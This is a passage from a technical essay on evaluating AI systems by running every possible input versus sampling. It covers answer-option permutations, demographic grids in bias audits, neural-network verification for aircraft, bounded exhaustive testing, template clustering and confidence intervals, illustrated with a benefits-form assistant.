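| Tokens, Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 29,451 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
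| The same tokens after repair | 248,320 | 3,681 | 22% | 1% |

A small sample becomes unreliable once developers have fixed most of the failures, which is also when they are most likely to want a clean verdict.

### Every order of the answer options

A multiple-choice question with four options has 24 possible orders, and the right answer is the same in all of them. *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model With Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (2023) was an early demonstration that models often miss it in at least one order. On BoolQ, a set of questions with two options, Llama2-7B got 61.8% under standard scoring but 8.2% when it had to be right in both orders. A model that always picked the first option would be right in one order of each question, so it would score zero on the stricter measure.

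Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 191 questions about images with the answer options in every possible order. Of these, 107 had four options and 84 had two, which gives 107 × 24 + 84 × 2 = 2,736 prompts. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, answered 79 questions (41.4%) correctly with the options in their original order. Its average accuracy over all orders was almost the same, at 40.3%. But it answered only 14 questions correctly in every order, so 65 of the 79 original successes depended on the order.

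Drawing a random question and a random order 300 times would have estimated the model's average accuracy to within about six percentage points, but it would not have shown which questions the model gets right in every order. If the model gets a question wrong in just one of its 24 orders, testing four orders at random has a one in six chance of finding the failure.

*FREAK* (2026) found a similar drop in commercial models from 2025. It kept one option in place and tested all six orders of the other three. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 42.7% accuracy but answered 33.0% of the questions correctly in all six orders. For o4-mini, the figures were 41.6% and 27.6%.

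Running every order is expensive for a whole benchmark, so researchers often test only rotations, in which each option moves along one place and the last becomes the first. A four-option question then needs four prompts. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) tested rotations on 1,140 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer in at least one rotation on 20% of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23% and Llama 3.1 8B on 55%. Testing the other 20 orders could only raise these percentages, although some of the changes may come from variation between runs.

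In *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025) measured how much such shortcuts lose. They ran every order of the options for 17 sets of questions on ten small models, which takes about 431,000 prompts per model. For each model and set, they calculated the share of questions whose answer ever changed, then checked how well a few orders predicted that share. Rotations use only 8.5% of the prompts but explained 95% of the variation in that share between models and question sets. Two random orders explained 48%, and this result depended heavily on which two were drawn.

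Rotations are therefore a good substitute for full enumeration when comparing models. They cannot certify that a model answers a particular question correctly in every order, because a model that passes all four rotations may still fail in one of the remaining 20 orders.

### Grids of personal attributes

Tests for discrimination often vary the attributes of a person described in a prompt and compare the model's decisions. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to help write prompt templates for 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. They filled each template with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 135 descriptions per decision and 9,450 prompts in total. For each prompt, they recorded the probability that Claude 2.0 would answer "yes",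 which was always meant to be the better outcome for the person. On average, the model favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and was less favourable to people over 60.

The full grid makes such averages easy to interpret. Every age group contains the same mix of genders and races, so a difference between the averages for two ages cannot come from gender or race. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) gives similar reasons for running all combinations of freelancers' attributes, and adds that the aim was not to represent the real market. A random sample of the grid would have estimated the same averages with wider margins of error.

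An average can hide individual failures, since the average difference may be zero if a model favours one group in half the decisions and another group in the rest. To reach a verdict with certainty from a grid, the evaluator first has to define failure for a single case, such as a decision that changes when only the applicant's race changes. Tamkin and colleagues had the data to count such cases, but they estimated typical effects instead.

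*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a much smaller grid of 32 applicants, formed from five attributes with two values each. Eighteen models rated each applicant ten times for a loan, a job interview and a rented flat. White men without degrees averaged 2.9 to 3.7 points out of 100 below Black women with degrees, who received the highest ratings. With only 32 prompts per setting, sampling would save almost nothing. The ratings have no pass mark, so they do not show whether any applicant would have been refused.

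*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese language models, combined 19 clinical cases with 32 patient descriptions and ran each of the 608 prompts 25 times. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a larger study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups than for others, although the clinical details were the same. Both studies ran every version of the patient, but only a selection of clinical cases.

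Few studies of complete spaces run each prompt more than once. Chupilkin ran each prompt ten times, Pan and colleagues three times, and the study of Chinese models 25 times. Five other studies avoided drawing tokens at random. Tamkin and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Goliakova and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers, while Kumar and colleagues and Tang and colleagues always took the most likely token. Both methods make results much more repeatable, although rounding can still change the result when two options have nearly equal probabilities. Neither method measures how often a model fails when users receive randomly drawn replies.

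A complete grid can contain faulty tests. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) re-examined the 70 decisions from Tamkin and colleagues and excluded five, which account for 675 of the 9,450 prompts. In two of the five, "yes" was not clearly the better outcome. In another, about a counsellor and a patient, the prompt gave the counsellor's gender but the patient's race. Human raters had checked only 29 of the 70 decisions. Running every prompt does not correct such mistakes, so a certain verdict on a faulty list may be wrong.

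*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found that changing the format of a discrimination audit can affect the results about as much as the applicants' demographic details do. Testing every case in one format therefore does not establish how the model behaves in another.

### Proving that a controller never breaks a rule

The clearest attempt to prove the absence of failure by enumeration involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated a large table of rules, then trained a set of neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the storage space. The networks have only a few inputs, but each is a measurement that can take any value in a range, so there are far too many combinations to run.

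*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) makes it possible to test every input to a neural network that advises aircraft. It adds a step that rounds each measurement to the nearest point on a grid before the network receives it. An evaluator can then run the network once for every combination of grid points and check whether its advice ever breaks a stated rule. The aircraft rounds its measurements the same way in flight, so the result covers every possible measurement rather than only a sample.

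Jia and Rinard explain that tools that analyse a network's internal calculations are slow, and that rounding errors in the tools' own arithmetic can make them unreliable. Running the network instead avoids these problems. Rounding the inputs makes the network's advice coarser, but earlier simulations had found the accuracy acceptable.

This method proves facts about single pieces of advice. An aircraft follows a series of them, and a network could obey a rule at each step and still lead the aircraft into a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) therefore examined whole encounters between aircraft. It divided an encounter's possible states into a finite number of cells and worked backwards from the unsafe ones, which required checking far fewer cells than working forwards from every starting point. It found the compressed prototype unsafe.

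For language models, the nearest equivalent is the brute-force check of tiny transformers by Gross and colleagues. An agency that replaces a free-text box with drop-down menus makes the same kind of change as Jia and Rinard. The inputs lose some detail, but an evaluator can test all of them.

### Which tests have small spaces

Most of these spaces are small only because the inputs are very short. A slightly larger version is often out of reach:

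| Kind of input | Small version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Menu choices | One request on the benefits form: 4,320 | Two requests in one conversation: 18.7 million |
| Personal attributes | Five with two values each: 32 | Ten with five values each: 9.8 million |
| Answer options | Orders of four options: 24 | Orders of ten options: 3.6 million |
| Additions | Two numbers up to 99: 10,000 | Two numbers up to 9,999: 100 million |
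| Tokens | One Qwen3.8-27B token: 248,320 | Two tokens: 62 billion |
| Codes | Four digits: 10,000 | Six letters or digits: 2.2 billion |

At 1.6 cents per prompt, running the 18.7 million two-request conversations would cost about $300,000, even if the second request cost nothing extra. The benefits assistant avoids this cost because it starts a new session for every request.

Tang and colleagues reached a similar limit when they moved from single tokens to more realistic tasks, such as answering a question about a name or completing a line of code. They had run the three basic tests on every token, but they ran these tasks on 2,000 failing tokens per model. The models failed at least one of the tasks on 71% of those tokens.

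Full enumeration is realistic for forms and menus, the possible orders of a few answer options, short codes and small grids of attributes. It is unrealistic for open dialogue, because there are too many possible messages to list and the model's reply affects what the user writes next. An agent's tools create the same problem. If a tool can return any of ten results at each of 20 steps, a single task has 10²⁰ possible sequences of results.

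Long documents are also too varied to list in full. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested models on 6,006 real job adverts, with four pairs of invented candidates for each. The candidates in each pair differed only in name. The 24,024 pairs are a large sample, but employers and applicants could write any number of other adverts and CVs.

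## When only part of the space can be listed

Many AI systems accept some inputs that an evaluator can list and others that nobody could list. Suppose the agency adds an optional text box to the benefits form, where users can describe anything the menus leave out. A request with an empty box is still one of the 4,320 prompts, which form a listed core. Requests with text in the box form an open remainder. An evaluator can run the whole core but can only sample the remainder.

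### Combining the two results

To combine the results, the evaluator needs to know how often people use the text box. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give the general rule for self-driving cars. The overall failure rate is the failure rate of each part of the space, multiplied by that part's share of use and added up. If w is the share of requests with text in the box,

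failure rate in use = (1 − w) × core's failure rate + w × remainder's failure rate

If every core prompt passes, and replies are repeatable and the grader is correct, the first term is zero. If n random draws from the remainder also pass, the rule of three limits the remainder's failure rate to about 3/n. With 95% confidence, then,

failure rate in use ≤ w × 3/n

Suppose the evaluator runs all 4,320 core prompts, plus 600 random requests from the log that have text in the box, and everything passes. The limit for the remainder is 3/600, or 0.5%. The evaluator could instead have spent the same 4,920 tests on random requests of both kinds, which gives a limit of 3/4,920, or 0.061%. Which plan gives the lower limit depends on w:

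| Requests with text in the box | Whole core plus 600 draws | 4,920 draws from all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.025% | 0.061% |
| 12.2% | 0.061% | 0.061% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.061% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 0.061% |

The two plans break even when 600/4,920, or about 12%, of requests contain text. At that share, 4,920 random requests would include about 600 with text, so both plans run about the same number of tests on the remainder. Running the core in full gives the lower limit whenever the core makes up a smaller share of the tests than of the requests. If 20% of requests contain text, the evaluator needs more than 5,400 tests in total, with at least 1,080 of them on the remainder, for enumeration to give the lower limit.

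Even when its limit is higher, the first plan gives certainty about the core. For example, it rules out a failure on the rare pension, whereas a random sample of 4,920 requests has a 61% chance of including none about that pension, which comes up in one request in 10,000. The result for the core also stays valid if different menu choices become popular. If more people start using the text box, the evaluator only has to change w, and a rise in w from 20% to 40% doubles the limit to 0.2%. If some core prompts fail, the evaluator can add their share of requests to the limit.

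All this depends heavily on the model giving the same reply whenever a prompt is repeated. Suppose replies vary, and 80 popular core prompts each make up 1% of requests and fail 3.6% of the time. One pass through the core then has about a 5% chance of finding no failures, although almost 3% of all requests fail. A clean pass therefore cannot support an upper limit on the failure rate much below 3%. Random requests avoid this problem, because 4,920 of them would include each popular prompt about 49 times. An agency with a hosted model should either test random requests or serve stored replies for the core.

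### Do small inputs stand for large ones?

The evaluator might also list and test part of the remainder, such as every short message, and hope that longer ones give the same results. Software testers call this bounded exhaustive testing. They justify it with Jackson's small scope hypothesis, which holds that most faults show up on some small input, so testing every input up to a small size should find most of them.

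In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, Marinov, Andoni and colleagues planted small faults in correct programs that handle data structures, then ran every valid input up to a chosen size. One program removed items from a search tree, a branching structure that keeps items in order. For this program, trees of up to six items exposed every planted fault that changed its behaviour. Covering every valid tree of up to seven items took 41,300 tests of adding and removing, which the computer generated and ran in seconds. These complete sets of small inputs were often better at exposing faults than the same number of random inputs from a somewhat larger range.

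*On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs* (Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues, 2012) repeated the experiment on programs written as logical rules. For a program that checks which points of a network are connected, the 2 inputs with one named object exposed 25% of the planted faults, the 72 inputs with two exposed 96%, and the 4,770 inputs with three exposed 100%. The size needed varies a lot between programs. For a program that plans a knight's tour of a chessboard, inputs of size five exposed no faults, while inputs of size six exposed 77%, nearly all the faults that inputs of any size could expose.

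*Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025) gives a plausible reason why this works: it would be strange for a five-line routine to handle every list of up to 1,007 items correctly and fail at 1,008. This reasoning applies to programs that process an input by doing essentially the same thing on a smaller version of it. But a program with a fixed storage limit may fail only on inputs large enough to fill the storage. Oetsch and colleagues also prove that, even for a simple class of logic programs, no general procedure can decide whether passing every input up to a given size means that the program is correct.

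The hypothesis has less support in larger programs. In *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing* (2005), Coppit, Yang and colleagues applied it to Galileo, a tool that NASA used to estimate the reliability of complex systems from diagrams of how their parts can fail. They spent a week running about 250,000 diagrams, covering all those with up to five events and no extra constraints. The tests exposed eight faults in Galileo, as well as three in its specification and three in the program they used as a grader. Running every diagram with six events would have taken 355 years, and their earlier work had found subtle interactions that need 15 or more events. They were not convinced that they had found all the significant faults.

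Random testing can also do about as well as a systematic search. In *Testing Container Classes*, Sharma, Gligoric, Marinov and colleagues (2011) compared the two on 13 programs that store collections of items. Random testing did better on four, the systematic method did better on five, and four were inconclusive. Random testing also found three real bugs that more advanced techniques had missed in earlier studies. The systematic method skipped inputs that looked equivalent, so the results are only indirect evidence of how random testing compares with running every small input.

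Raising the size limit may not help much either. *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) describes a tool that tested small programs known to be faulty. Results were fairly similar at every size limit above the smallest. Of the 21 faulty programs the tool missed, 17 had faults it could not have caught at any size.

The case is even weaker for language models. A search-tree routine repeats the same few steps however many items it handles, and Oetsch and colleagues could estimate a suitable input size from the text of each program. A language model has no comparable text from which to make that estimate. It may answer every short message correctly and still lose track of a condition the user mentioned ten paragraphs earlier. The theorems about input length for transformers offer little practical help.

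Some faults in language models appear on small inputs. Tang and colleagues found their glitch tokens by asking about one token at a time. But the number of possible messages grows so fast with length that testing them all soon becomes too expensive. With a vocabulary of 1,000 common words and one fixed set of menu choices, there are a million two-word messages, which would cost $16,000 to run at 1.6 cents each. Three-word messages would cost $16 million, and most people need more than three words to describe their circumstances. A random sample of real messages would be far cheaper and more relevant.

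### Cutting a continuous range into steps

Some inputs cannot all be listed because they are measurements that can take any value in a range. In driving tests, a scenario can include the angle of the sun or the friction of the road. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) describes the number of possible scenarios as virtually infinite. Testers can make the space finite by choosing a few values from each range, but Zhao and colleagues give the arbitrariness of these choices as one reason that claims of full coverage lack credibility.

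Suppose the benefits form asks for monthly income, up to $5,000. Testing every multiple of $100 gives 51 incomes, and combining them with the 4,320 menu choices makes 220,320 prompts, which cost about $3,500 to run. Suppose also that the income limit for one benefit has risen from $1,210 to $1,240, but the assistant still uses the old figure. It wrongly turns away people who earn between the two limits, but it passes all 220,320 tests because no multiple of $100 lies in that gap.

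Steps of $10 would expose the mistake but take about ten times as many tests. Testing incomes just below and just above each limit in the agency's rules would take far fewer. This works because the evaluator knows where the correct answer changes, but it would miss a model that gives a wrong answer at some arbitrary income in the middle of the range.

Coppit and colleagues faced the same choice. Their software could not generate real numbers, so they gave the parts in each diagram failure rates from a small set of values. One diagram used a rate of 0.01, which was high enough for two standard methods of calculation to give different answers. The methods agree only when failures are sufficiently unlikely, a condition the specification had left out. A set containing only very low rates would probably have missed the problem.

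The agency could instead change the form so that users choose an income band from a menu. The list of possible inputs would then be complete again. Jia and Rinard took the same approach when they rounded the inputs to their aircraft network. The agency would have to set the band edges exactly at the limits in its rules, since otherwise one band would contain both people who qualify and people who don't.

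### Many variants of one template

A complete list can also be narrow. All 4,320 core prompts come from one template, and many benchmarks also contain groups of closely related problems. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much this matters by testing a small Qwen model on school maths problems made from templates with changeable names and numbers. Each test had 100 problems, but the number of templates varied.

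When the 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval contained the score for the whole pool 99% of the time. When the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points and the interval contained the pool's score only 54% of the time. The interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so an evaluator could not have told from its width that the second estimate was less reliable.

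The usual formula treats the 100 results as independent, but variants of one template tend to pass or fail together. In Qiu's data, the correlation between two variants of the same template, ρ, was 0.74. Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance. With V variants of each template, it is

design effect = 1 + (V − 1) × ρ

For ten variants the design effect is 7.66, so the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Qiu widened the intervals by the square root of the design effect, about 2.8, and they then contained the pool's score 93% of the time. When a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the widened intervals contained the pool's score only 76% of the time.

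Running every variant of one template tells an evaluator little about other templates. By the same formula, V variants of a single template give as much information about the average score across templates as V/(1 + (V − 1) × ρ) independent problems. As V grows, this approaches 1/ρ, which is 1.35 here, so running all 4,320 variants, or 100,000, would be worth little more than one problem. Full enumeration gives a certain verdict for the template it covers, but an agency that writes a second form has to test that one separately.

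Grouping can also make the sample from the remainder less informative. Suppose the 600 messages with text in the box came from 60 people who each wrote ten. If a person's messages tend to pass or fail together, the evaluator can safely count only 60 independent draws. The limit for the remainder then rises from 0.5% to about 5%. Since 20% of requests have text in the box, the combined limit rises from 0.1% to 1%.

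The size of the effect depends on the model and the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and the correlation within a project is only about 0.04. Choosing 40 tasks from two projects still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Qiu could predict this increase from the published results of other systems. Ten earlier submissions were enough to predict the typical increase to within 3%.

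An evaluator cannot make the same correction when all the tasks come from one group. A common method is to resample whole projects and see how much the score changes. When all 40 tasks came from one project, there were no other projects to resample, and the resulting intervals never contained the true score.

### Targeted tests or draws from real use

So far, the evaluator has drawn messages from the log in the proportions of real use. Many testers would rather write difficult messages, just as companies that build self-driving cars often prefer staged dangerous situations to ordinary miles. Zhao and colleagues work out when this is better. They assume that the system has one fault, which causes a share q of ordinary requests to fail, and that each targeted test has a probability d of exposing it. If the developers completely fix the fault whenever a test exposes it, the expected failure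 rate after t tests is

with draws from use: q × (1 − q)^t

with targeted tests: q × (1 − d)^t

Targeted tests are better only if d is greater than q. A tester who guesses well can easily meet this condition, especially when failures are rare, but one who writes messages that no user would send may not.

Zhao and colleagues also consider a tester who divides the tests equally between n parts of the space when the fault lies in only one of them. Equal division is better if that part's share of use is well below 1/n, and worse if it is well above. Suppose the evaluator has 120 tests, and the assistant fails on a fifth of the requests about one of the 12 benefits:

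| That benefit's share of requests | Chance that 120 draws from use miss the fault | Chance that ten tests per benefit miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.2% | 10.7% |
| 8.3% (one in 12) | 13.3% | 10.7% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 10.7% |

Missing the fault also does more harm when the benefit is popular. In the first row, the expected failure rate after testing and repair is 0.01% with draws from use and 0.54% with equal division. In the last row, the rates are 0.16% and 0.02%. An evaluator who doesn't know which benefit has the fault therefore risks more by neglecting the popular ones.

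A clean result on targeted tests also doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate in use. Zhao and colleagues note that this rate remains unknown even after a tester has covered every category on a list. To estimate it, the evaluator has to know how the tests were chosen within each category and weight each category's results by how often it comes up in use.

If the text box is new, the agency has no log to sample from, so it might ask another language model to write realistic messages. Zhao and colleagues discuss the equivalent problem for driving simulators. The gap between a failure rate measured in simulation and one measured on the road has three sources: sampling error in the simulation, sampling error on the road, and the simulator's own bias. Running more simulated tests reduces only the sampling error in the simulation.

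They propose accepting a simulator if its estimate is close enough to the real-world estimate with high probability. In their made-up example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The probability that the two estimates agree within two percentage points is about 83%, so the simulator fails a 95% requirement. This check is weak for rare failures, because a small sample from the road will usually contain none. An agency that compared invented messages with its first few hundred real ones would have the same problem.

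### Does a complete set need error bars?

Evaluators disagree about whether to report a confidence interval after running every item in a set. *LLM4SCREENLIT* takes the stricter view that an interval is invalid once a model has classified every abstract in a literature review. It makes exceptions for estimating whether one model is generally better than another across many reviews, or how much a model's answers vary when given the same abstract again.

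The guidance also advises against binomial intervals for a random sample of abstracts, on the grounds that abstracts are unlikely to be independent and identically distributed. This advice is too broad, because if the evaluator picks abstracts individually at random from a fixed list, the random selection justifies the interval, no matter how similar some of them are. The problem Qiu found arises when evaluators pick whole groups.

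NIST puts more weight on the wider population of similar questions. Its report analyses 22 language models on three benchmarks. The intervals for accuracy on similar questions are wider than those for accuracy on the benchmark itself because they include the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. As a result, two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

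NIST also gives an interval for the fixed benchmark, because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. A complete set therefore has an error bar unless its results are repeatable. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, makes the interval for a fixed benchmark too wide.

The two positions are compatible because they apply to different claims. The literature-screening guidance shows why the wider claim needs an interval. Across 24 software engineering reviews, the accuracy of language models ranged from 34% to 85%, so an exact score for one review would have been a poor guide to the next.

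Suppose the benefits assistant gives repeatable replies and fails on 40 of the 4,320 core prompts. Its failure fraction on the form is 0.93%, with no sampling error. The usual formula would add a margin of 0.29 percentage points either side, which is wrong for this form. That margin would also be wrong for the agency's other forms, and probably much too narrow, because all 4,320 results come from one template and contain no information about how much forms differ. The agency would have to test several other forms to calculate a margin for them.
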